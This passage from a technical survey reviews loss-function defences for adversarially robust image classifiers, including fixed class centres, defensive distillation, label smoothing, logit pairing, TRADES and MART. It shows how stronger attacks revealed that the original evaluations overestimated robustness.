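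The Carlini–Wagner attack also casts doubt on the MMC network's robustness. The average L2 change the attack needed to succeed was 0.07 for the cross-entropy network, 0.17 for the MMC network and 0.63 for an adversarially trained one. Spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, a change of 0.17 is about 0.8/255 per value, which is a tenth of the budget at which the MMC network supposedly kept 24.8% accuracy.

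Pang and colleagues also used SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the gradient from the effect of random changes to the image. The estimate becomes more accurate with a larger batch size, the number of random changes per step. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 4,096 and then 8,192 reduced accuracy under the untargeted attack from 57% to 41% and then 37%. Pang and colleagues saw this convergence towards the PGD results as evidence against gradient masking.

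SPSA took ten steps, so the fair comparison is with ten-step PGD, which left 36.0% accuracy. The two attacks agree closely, which suggests that PGD computed its gradients correctly. But both attacks tried to increase the distance from the true centre, so their agreement doesn't show whether that was a good goal.

### Aiming at every wrong centre

Tramèr and colleagues first looked at the logits, which for this classifier are negative distances to the centres. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the rest were near −200. The spacing of the centres explains these values if the distances are squared, because features exactly at one centre have a squared distance of 222 to each of the others.

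Dividing the logits by a large constant, the usual remedy for such gaps, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. One likely reason is that an image near its own centre is about equally far from all nine wrong centres, so cross-entropy pushes its features towards all nine at once, straight towards the origin. The features must move a distance of 10 to reach the origin, where they are equally far from every centre. If they moved towards a single wrong centre instead, they would be as close to it as to their own after only 7.45.

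The successful attack minimised ‖z − μ_t‖² for each wrong class t in turn. At a budget of 0.031, it reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

The fixed-centre network that Croce and Hein reduced to zero accuracy with DLR was a deeper MMC network, a ResNet-110 with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts left its accuracy at about 86% with cross-entropy, but at only 0.5% to 1.9% with the margin loss. The attack therefore did not need a separate run for each wrong class, as long as it compared the right class with the highest-scoring wrong one.

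### Why the original attacks missed so much

Tramèr and colleagues say that the original evaluation contained no analysis of adaptive attacks and that its PGD attack maximised cross-entropy, but Pang and colleagues describe attacks on the MMC loss itself. Croce and Hein's figures support Pang and colleagues' account, because a cross-entropy attack that leaves 86% accuracy could hardly have produced the reported 31.4%.

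The next table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

| Attack | What it changes | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, untargeted | increases distance to the true centre | 24.8% |
| Pang and colleagues, targeted | reduces distance to one wrong centre | 26.6% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, rescaled logits | increases cross-entropy | 18% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, final attack | reduces distance to each wrong centre in turn | < 0.5% |

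The untargeted attack used an inconsistent loss, because features can move away from the true centre without approaching another. In an appendix, Pang and colleagues give a better loss for causing misclassification, which is the loss for the nearest wrong class minus the loss for the true class. They used it in the Carlini–Wagner attack but not in PGD or SPSA, which explains why the defence looked so much worse under Carlini–Wagner.

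The targeted attack used essentially the same loss as the final attack by Tramèr and colleagues. The main known difference is that the targeted attack aimed for one wrong class per image instead of nine. If each attempt failed independently on 26.6% of images, four attempts would reduce accuracy to 0.5%. Real failures are correlated, because some images are harder to attack than others, so more than four attempts may be needed, but the final attack made nine. The number of steps or restarts may also have differed.

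### Fixed centres with adversarial training

Pang and colleagues expected the MMC loss to work well with adversarial training. If training includes both a clean image and its attacked version, the loss pulls both towards the same centre and therefore towards each other. Other methods need an extra penalty to do this.

They trained the ResNet-32 on ten-step PGD examples at 8/255 and tested it with 50 steps of untargeted PGD.

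| Training attack | Loss | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Cross-entropy | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Targeted | MMC | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |
| Untargeted | Cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Untargeted | MMC | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

The gain at 8/255 is 5.7 points with targeted training examples but 1.1 with untargeted ones. The 5.7-point gain is doubtful because doubling the perturbation budget lowered accuracy by 32 points for the cross-entropy network but only 8 for the MMC network, which suggests that the attack was failing on the MMC network.

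Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained MMC network with a reported accuracy of 55.0%, which matches the last row. AutoAttack lowered this to 43.48%, and Square Attack alone lowered it to 49.73%, so the original PGD attack had overestimated the network's robustness. The network with 53.5% accuracy has no published AutoAttack result.

Mądry and colleagues' much larger network has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the MMC network's 43.48% is respectable for a ResNet-32. Croce and Hein did not test the cross-entropy network in the third row, which would be the right comparison. If its accuracy fell by only 3 points under AutoAttack, as that of Mądry and colleagues' network did, it would have about 51% and beat the MMC network. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences made adversarial training less effective, because the training attack did not reliably find adversarial examples.

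### Earlier and later designs

Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) introduced the simplex centres in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*. They assumed that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread. Under this assumption, the average distance from a feature to the boundary between two classes grows with the distance between their centres. The closest pair determines the overall robustness, so equal spacing is best. However, these distances are in feature space, and they gave little protection against changes to the pixels. In the first results table, targeted PGD left this classifier with at most 1% accuracy.

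Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) applied a similar idea to the hidden layers in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. Their prototype conformity loss pulls the features of an image towards a prototype for its class and pushes them away from the other prototypes. They aim to keep the outputs an attacker can reach from images of one class from overlapping with those reachable from images of other classes.

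AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the defended ResNet-110 from a reported 32.32% to 0.28%. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD with cross-entropy left 17.0% accuracy with steps of a tenth of the perturbation budget, but 4.4% with steps of twice the budget. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient attacks, so large, almost random jumps work better.

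Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (2023) aimed for a cloud instead of a point in *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training*. The features of class i should follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction, centred on 70 times the one-hot vector eᵢ. For each class in a training batch, the loss compares the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ of the features with these targets:

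loss = tr(Σ) − log |Σ| − K + ‖m − 70eᵢ‖²

Here tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances, |Σ| is the determinant and K is the number of classes. Another term discourages outliers. The predicted class is the one with the largest output, as in an ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, a large network trained this way had 96.2% clean accuracy, compared with 95.8% for cross-entropy. Under five steps of PGD at a budget of 0.04, it still had about 85%, far more than adversarial training achieves at a smaller budget. The other attacks make this figure hard to believe:

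- SPSA left only about 57% at a budget of 0.02. If both results are for the same network, an attack without gradients did much better than a white-box attack with twice the budget.
- DeepFool needed an average change of 2.53 times the length of the image itself to fool a ResNet-18 trained with the new loss. An attacker allowed that much could replace the whole picture.
- By the same measure, adversarial training made a cross-entropy ResNet-18 less robust, lowering its figure from 1.43 to 0.48.

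The attack loss may be part of the problem. Ali and colleagues describe an attacker who maximises the loss over a batch of 100 images. If this was the training loss, the attacker could increase it without causing any misclassifications by moving the features of a class closer together, because −log |Σ| grows without limit as their spread shrinks. The outputs work as ordinary logits, so PGD with the margin loss or AutoAttack would have been easy to run, but the evaluation included neither.

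A more recent approach encourages a simplex without fixing it in advance. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) adds a penalty to adversarial training:

penalty = ‖WᵀW − αI − β11ᵀ‖²

The columns of W are the last layer's weight vectors, one per class, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a vector of ones. The penalty is zero when all the weight vectors have the same length and every pair forms the same angle. The method is for long-tailed data, in which some classes have far more images than others. The common classes dominate training and distort the spacing, which leaves rare classes with small margins. This imbalance is a better reason to impose a simplex than the original density argument, because Su and colleagues found that adversarial training on balanced classes already produces one. The paper's theorem links a larger smallest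 angle to a larger certified margin, but wider angles increase the distance in pixels only if the network does not also become steeper.

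## Do softened labels or penalties on large outputs help?

Softened labels and penalties on large outputs can make PGD fail, but they do little to protect a classifier trained only on unaltered images. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained such a classifier on CIFAR-10 with softened labels, which give some weight to the wrong classes. It kept about 75% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255, while the same network trained with one-hot labels kept 0%. An attack with better starting points reduced the softened-label network's accuracy to 0.15%.

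### Defensive distillation

Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network by training a small one on its output probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by using the same architecture for both networks:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on one-hot targets with a softmax temperature τ, which divides the logits.
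2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network on these probabilities, again at temperature τ.
4. Set τ back to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

Suppose the teacher's logits for the cat picture are (40, 20, 0) and τ = 20. The soft label is then (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), which gives dog more weight than ship. Papernot and colleagues expected this extra information to reduce overfitting. They also argued that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the output probabilities less sensitive to the pixels, but this is wrong for confident predictions. With two classes and a logit gap of 20, the slope of the probability with respect to the gap is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at τ = 1 and 0.01 at τ = 20.

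Their attack made large changes to a few pixels, altering at most 112 input values. For 100 test images from each dataset, they tried to make the classifier predict each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives the success rates.

| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
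| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At τ = 1, the second network still learned from the teacher's soft labels, yet the attack succeeded about as often as without distillation. The drop in attack success at higher temperatures therefore comes from the temperature, not the soft labels. Yang's networks, trained on one-hot targets at a high temperature, resisted PGD in the same way.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and to 482 in one distilled at temperature τ = 100. As in Yang's networks, the logits stay large when τ returns to 1, so the gradients of the softmax outputs round to zero. Papernot and colleagues' attack used those gradients.

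Running the same attack on the logits doesn't solve the problem, because it treats all logit changes as equally important. It may reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises another class's logit from −40 to −20, even though that class has no chance of winning. Carlini and Wagner instead divided the logits by τ, applied softmax and used the gradients of the result. With two smaller changes to the method, their attack on the distilled network reached its target class on 96.4% of images and altered 36 pixels on average. Against the ordinary network it succeeded on 86% of images and altered 45 pixels on average, but they had tuned it for the distilled network.

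Carlini and Wagner later reached every target on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with each of their L0, L2 and L∞ attacks. On MNIST, the correlation between the distillation temperature and the average L2 change needed was only −0.05. Compared with an ordinary network, distillation raised the average L2 change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that distillation "added almost no value", which seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10. Still, a change of 0.60 spread evenly over the image is less than 3/255 per pixel value.

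*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also protects against FGSM. Carlini and Wagner note that this protection remains after the attacker divides the logits by τ, a result that is still unexplained. However, FGSM takes only one step, so its failure does not cast doubt on the iterative attacks that succeeded.

### Label smoothing and the finite logit gap

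Label smoothing needs no teacher. It takes a share α of the target's weight and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

target for the true class = 1 − α + α/K

target for each wrong class = α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the nine wrong classes gets 0.01. Let Mᵢ = z_y − zᵢ be the gap between the true class's logit and that of wrong class i. Fu and colleagues show that the cross-entropy with these targets is

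loss = (α/K) Σ_{i≠y} Mᵢ + log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(−Mᵢ))

The second term is ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the gaps grow. The first term rises with the gaps. The derivative with respect to the gap for one wrong class u is

∂loss/∂M_u = α/K − exp(−M_u) / (1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(−Mᵢ))

The fraction is the softmax probability of class u, so the derivative is zero when every wrong class has a probability of exactly α/K. All the gaps are then equal, and solving for their common value gives

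M = log(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

For α = 0.1 and ten classes, this is log 91, or 4.51. With one-hot targets, α is zero, so a larger gap always lowers the loss.

Fu and colleagues also measured the approximate range of the logits in trained networks. The last column gives the width of that range.

| α | Target for the true class | Gap that minimises the loss | Measured spread of the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
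| 0 (one-hot) | 1 | no limit | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.51 | 5.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 3.19 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The theory predicts the logits well, but a smaller gap between logits does not by itself change robustness, because rescaling the logits leaves every decision the same.

Besides rescaling the logits, label smoothing pushes every training image towards the same gap between the correct class's logit and the others, because the loss rises if the gap is larger or smaller. This may flatten the network's output around the training images but, as with tanh, it does not by itself move the decision boundary further from them.

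### The case for label smoothing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, cite a 2016 finding by Warde-Farley and Goodfellow that label smoothing gives a small amount of robustness. When Kannan and colleagues tested label smoothing on ImageNet, a ResNet-101 kept only 1.6% accuracy under PGD.

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, made stronger claims. They compared four ways to distribute the weight α, this time among the wrong classes only. For the cat picture with logits (2, 1, 0) and α = 0.1, three of the targets are:

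- standard smoothing: (0.9, 0.05, 0.05)
- "adversarial" smoothing, which gives all the weight to the class with the lowest logit: (0.9, 0, 0.1)
- "second-best" smoothing, which gives it to the highest-scoring wrong class: (0.9, 0.1, 0)

The fourth method is a compromise between the first two. Goibert and Dohmatob prove that each method amounts to ordinary cross-entropy plus α times a penalty on logit gaps. For the cat picture, the added penalties are 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1. The second-best version penalises the lead over the runner-up, whereas a large-margin loss encourages it.

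They explain the expected benefit with an argument from Shafahi and colleagues, who had asked whether label smoothing and logit squeezing could replace adversarial training. If the logits change linearly with the pixels, an L∞ attack with budget ε can make class j overtake the true class y when

ε ≥ (z_y − zⱼ) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓzⱼ‖₁

Smoothing shrinks the gradient difference in the denominator, which should make the attack harder. But it also shrinks the lead z_y − zⱼ in the numerator, which Goibert and Dohmatob replace with 1. The required budget grows only if the gradient difference shrinks by a larger factor than the lead.

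Their best theoretical evidence comes from a toy problem with two classes, normally distributed features and a linear classifier. Robust accuracy has an exact formula in this setting, so gradient masking cannot distort it. The classifier trained with adversarial smoothing put more weight on the reliable features and was more accurate under attack than the classifier with the best clean accuracy, especially when α was small. Softened labels can therefore make a decision boundary more robust, at least in a linear model.

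The results for neural networks are less convincing. They come from a small convolutional network trained on MNIST with standard label smoothing, and the Carlini–Wagner attack had no fixed perturbation budget.

| Training | Clean | BIM, ε = 0.05 | BIM, ε = 0.2 | BIM, ε = 0.4 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 99.0% | 94.6% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.005 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 2.2% |
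| Smoothing, α = 0.4 | 98.6% | 94.2% | 39.8% | 16.5% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial training | 98.2% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 49.8% | 44.2% |

Lowering the true class's target from 1 to 0.995 may not make the network much more robust. It raises measured accuracy at the largest budget from zero to 81.5%, well above adversarial training, but doubling the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is a standard sign of a failed attack. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, this network differed very little from the network trained on one-hot targets.

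On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, label smoothing with α = 0.4 raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 1.5% to 15.9%. Goibert and Dohmatob say in a footnote that more attack iterations would have broken the models.

### Stronger attacks on label smoothing

Fu and colleagues ran a wider range of attacks on a large residual network for CIFAR-10. They chose α = 0.9 because it gave the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD. The comparison network was adversarially trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, and the budget was 8/255 throughout.

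| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD on the margin loss, 20 steps | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| PGD with a new target class at each of 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| APGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from 20 starting points with diverse logits | 0.15% | 49.13% |
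| Transfer of PGD examples from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

A single FGSM step lowers the smoothed network's accuracy more than 20 steps of PGD do, although PGD should be the stronger attack. The transfer attack uses no information about the smoothed network and still fools it on most images, so the 74.83% accuracy under white-box PGD can't be close to the true robust accuracy.

PGD fails here for a different reason than it does on distilled networks. At α = 0.9 the logit gap is below 1, so softmax does not saturate, and switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss makes almost no difference. Better starting points and larger steps help much more, which suggests that PGD gets stuck near the original image. Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Accuracy was 37.83% when the attack started from the original image, but 8.49% when it started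 from an all-black one.

Fu and colleagues say they do not know why label smoothing has this effect, but they still recommend it where a quick, low level of defence is enough. That recommendation is hard to justify, because an attacker with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and standard PGD can defeat label smoothing.

### Penalties on the logits

A trainer can also limit the logits directly. Kannan and colleagues proposed three penalties to add to the classification loss:

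- Logit squeezing penalises the size of each image's logit vector.
- Clean logit pairing penalises the squared distance between the logits of two randomly chosen training images.
- Adversarial logit pairing penalises the squared distance between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version.

Squeezing affects the gap in much the same way as label smoothing. With ten classes and a penalty of 0.5 × ‖z‖², the total loss is smallest at a gap of 0.88, as is the label-smoothing loss with α = 0.88. Adding a constant to every logit changes the squeezing penalty but not the label-smoothing loss. Clean logit pairing shrinks the gaps too, because two random images usually belong to different classes.

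Kannan and colleagues reported 86.4% accuracy for logit squeezing on MNIST under PGD at a budget of 0.3, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. They trained the logit-squeezing network on images with random noise but no attacked images. Training with noise but without logit squeezing raised accuracy to about 25%.

Kannan and colleagues had not released their logit pairing models, so Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) had to train their own versions for *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They first ran PGD with its usual settings, then with more and larger steps, and finally with 10,000 random restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10.

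| Dataset and training | Usual PGD | Larger and more steps | Many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

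Logit squeezing beats adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 11 points under the usual attack, but does worse by 5 points when the attack is restarted many times. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that the penalties can create many local maxima in which PGD gets stuck. A single run of the gradient-free attack SPSA was less effective than restarts, leaving the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing at 54.1% accuracy.

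### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing drew the most attention because of its results on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Their attacks took at most ten steps.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD on a released model for up to 1,000 steps. The targeted attack reached the chosen class on 98.6% of images and reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and an untargeted attack reduced it to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The 27.9% has therefore not been directly refuted, but ten steps are too few to support it, since Engstrom and colleagues found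 that accuracy fell significantly when they raised the number of steps from 20 to 100.

They also point out two departures from Mądry and colleagues' method. The version they analysed computes the classification loss on clean images, so the attacked images enter only through the pairing penalty. It also trains on targeted attacks, which are easier to resist than untargeted ones.

Mosbach and colleagues found that some of the benefit may be real on smaller datasets. When half the training images were attacked, adding the pairing penalty raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9% on MNIST and from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10. When all of them were attacked, the penalty lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7% on MNIST and from 6.7% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images and has a sampling error of about one point, so only the CIFAR-10 gain is clearly larger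 than the error. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the gains reflect real robustness or a loss surface that is harder to attack.

### Spoken words and text as targets

A target can also spread its information over thousands of entries. In 2021, Chen and colleagues replaced one-hot targets with images. They had a computer voice speak each class name and converted the recording into a spectrogram, a 64 by 64 picture of the loudness of each pitch over time, with values from −80 to 0. Every image of a bird had the same spectrogram as its target. The network produced a picture of this size, and the classifier chose the class whose spectrogram was nearest to the network's output.

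Spectrogram targets lower clean accuracy only slightly. A ResNet-110 trained on them reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and 69.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.2% and 70.0% for one-hot targets. Constant pictures, in which every entry has the same value, reached only 89.4% on CIFAR-10 and 24.5% on CIFAR-100.

Chen and colleagues hypothesise that varied, high-dimensional targets provide a stronger error signal. A simpler explanation for the poor result with constant pictures is that those targets are too close together. They all lie on one line, and with 100 classes spread over a range of 80, neighbouring targets differ by only 0.8 per entry.

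The attacks were poorly suited to the new output. Chen and colleagues used a loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for errors above 1. An untargeted attack on this loss has the same flaw as the untargeted attacks on Saito and Roy's codewords, because moving the output away from the true target does not necessarily bring it closer to any other class.

Chen and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which avoid this fault because they reduce the distance to the spectrogram of a wrong class. But they targeted only one random class per image, and the iterative version took five steps of ε/5, so a pixel could change by the full ε only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step.

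Text embeddings are a more common kind of dense target. The CLIP model turns images and sentences into vectors in the same space. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025), the target for a class is the vector for the sentence "This is a photo of a [class]". The classifier picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. Fine-tuning updates the image encoder using cross-entropy on the cosine similarities divided by a temperature.

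Using text embeddings as targets gives one score per class, so PGD and AutoAttack work unchanged. Logit gaps can still be large, since a cosine difference of 0.2 becomes a gap of 20 at a temperature of 0.01. Text embeddings also place related classes near each other. If the unit-length vectors for cat and dog had a cosine of 0.9, they would be 0.45 apart, compared with 1.41 for one-hot targets. The shorter distance would make it easier for an attacker to change the prediction from cat to dog, unless the image encoder were also less sensitive to pixel changes. Text targets are used mainly so that the model can classify images into classes it was never fine-tuned on, and the 2025 paper tries to improve robustness by weighting the loss instead.

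### Accuracy, calibration and transfer

Label smoothing has little effect on clean accuracy. In Fu and colleagues' tests, it lowered accuracy from 95.44% to 94.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.10% to 80.50% on CIFAR-100. In Goibert and Dohmatob's tests, it raised a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.6% to 89.5% at α = 0.4.

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the images it classifies with a confidence of 0.8. Fu and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Müller, Kornblith and Hinton as evidence that label smoothing improves calibration. But it can't do so at the amount of smoothing that defeated PGD. With α = 0.9, the training target for the true class is a probability of 0.19, but the network was right on 94.74% of test images. Multiplying the logits by a constant after training could correct much of this underconfidence without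 changing any decision.

Defensive distillation made transfer attacks slightly harder. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and required the wrong class to lead by a set margin in the logits. A margin of about 20 was enough for nearly all the examples to fool another ordinary network, while fooling a distilled network took a margin of 40. Attackers choose the margin, so they can overcome this defense by raising it.

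Softened labels can also be combined with adversarial training, but they do not always help. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that smoothing the classifier-assigned labels of extra images reduced robust accuracy.

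## Does the loss matter when the network is trained on attacked images?

The loss still matters in adversarial training, but much less than the training data. With the same network, data and perturbation budget, recent losses have raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Extra training images have raised it by 9 to 14 points on a network of the same design. TRADES, the best-known loss for adversarial training, once seemed to gain nine points over ordinary adversarial training, but much of that gain disappears when the ordinary training stops at the right time.

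### Two places for a loss

Mądry and colleagues' objective is a worst case inside an average: training minimises the average, over the training images, of the highest loss within the perturbation budget. A training program approximates this by alternating two operations:

1. Attack the image x by taking several gradient steps that raise a loss, which gives an attacked image x′.
2. Change the weights slightly to lower a loss on x′.

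Mądry and colleagues used cross-entropy both to craft the attacks and to train the network. Suppose the attack changes the cat picture's logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1.2, 0). The probabilities change from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.386, 0.472, 0.142), and cross-entropy rises from 0.41 to 0.95. The training update then adjusts the weights to reduce this higher loss.

The attack and the weight update can use different losses, but x′ is then no longer the worst image for the loss that the update lowers. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) compares three attack losses. Networks trained with an attack that maximised the change in the predicted probabilities were less robust than those trained with attacks that maximised cross-entropy or the logit margin. The attack loss also matters in testing. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar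 and Jelasity, 2026) describes an untargeted attack, starting from cross-entropy, that is almost as strong as AutoAttack's targeted attacks and needs less computation.

For the update, there is a theoretical argument for cross-entropy. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, consider a network whose average worst-case loss is ρ. They bound the share of images that an attacker can move to a point where a wrong class has probability p or more:

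- with cross-entropy, the share is at most ρ / (−log(1 − p))
- with the squared error (1 − p_y)², it is at most ρ / p²

As p approaches 1, the cross-entropy bound falls to zero and the squared-error bound falls only to ρ. But ρ is on a different scale for each loss, so the formulas do not show which network is better. They also give only a weak limit on ordinary mistakes. If the worst-case cross-entropy averages 1, at most 22% of images can reach a wrong class with 99% confidence, but the corresponding limit on all misclassifications is 144%, so every image could still be misclassified.

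### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error, which is the error under attack, into two parts. The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attack within the budget can move across a decision boundary.

Natural accuracy and robust accuracy can conflict sharply. In a toy example, a line is divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a natural and robust error of 50%.

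TRADES has one term for each kind of error:

loss = −log p_y(x) + β × max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are equal. For the cat picture, the first term is 0.41 and the divergence is 0.16. With β = 6, the usual setting, the loss is 0.41 + 6 × 0.16, or 1.37. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β.)

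The penalty does not depend on the label. If the network wrongly classifies both the original and the attacked picture as a dog, with the same probabilities, the penalty is zero and only the first term counts the mistake. The penalty can therefore be computed on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with unlabelled images, using a normally trained network's predictions as their targets.

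The attack in TRADES maximises the same divergence. At the original image, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so an attack that started there would never move. TRADES therefore first adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the image. Adversarial logit pairing also penalises changed outputs, but its attack maximises the classification loss instead of the penalty.

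Zhang and colleagues varied β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.0 points. On MNIST, where the classes are easier to tell apart, clean accuracy hardly changes.

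### How much did TRADES gain?

On a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.30% and 47.04%. The boundary error, as measured by this attack, was 28 points for TRADES and 40 for ordinary adversarial training, but TRADES had a natural error about two points higher.

TRADES keeps its advantage under stronger attacks. Its network had 56.43% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD and 53.08% under AutoAttack, where Mądry and colleagues' network had 44.04%. However, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes TRADES networks that appear more robust than they are, so a PGD result alone is not enough to show that a new TRADES network is robust.

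Only part of the nine-point gap is due to the loss. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that robust accuracy on test images peaks during adversarial training and then declines, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Stopping near the peak let ordinary adversarial training match the gains of nearly every newer method. Their network had 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the TRADES network, which was half as wide.

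Other training settings matter as much as the loss. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that a slightly different penalty on large weights could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) kept the TRADES loss and added small worst-case changes to the weights during training. A WideResNet-34-10 trained this way reached 56.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points more than with TRADES alone.

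Comparing separately published networks is therefore an unreliable way to judge the effect of a loss. *MixACM* (2021) lists several networks of the same size as Mądry and colleagues'. One trained with an added triplet loss, which pulls an attacked image's features towards its own class and away from another, had 47.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another, trained with a method designed only to make adversarial training faster, had 44.83%. That is 0.8 points above Mądry and colleagues' network, so a gain of less than a point between two papers may have nothing to do with the loss.

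### MART

TRADES gives the same weight to a changed prediction whether or not the network was right about the original image. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) proposed MART in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, on the view that images the network already gets wrong need more attention:

loss = −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max over i ≠ y of pᵢ(x′)) + λ × KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) × (1 − p_y(x))

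The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second grows with the probability of the most probable wrong class. The third is the TRADES penalty, multiplied by one minus the probability that the network assigns to the true class on the unaltered image.

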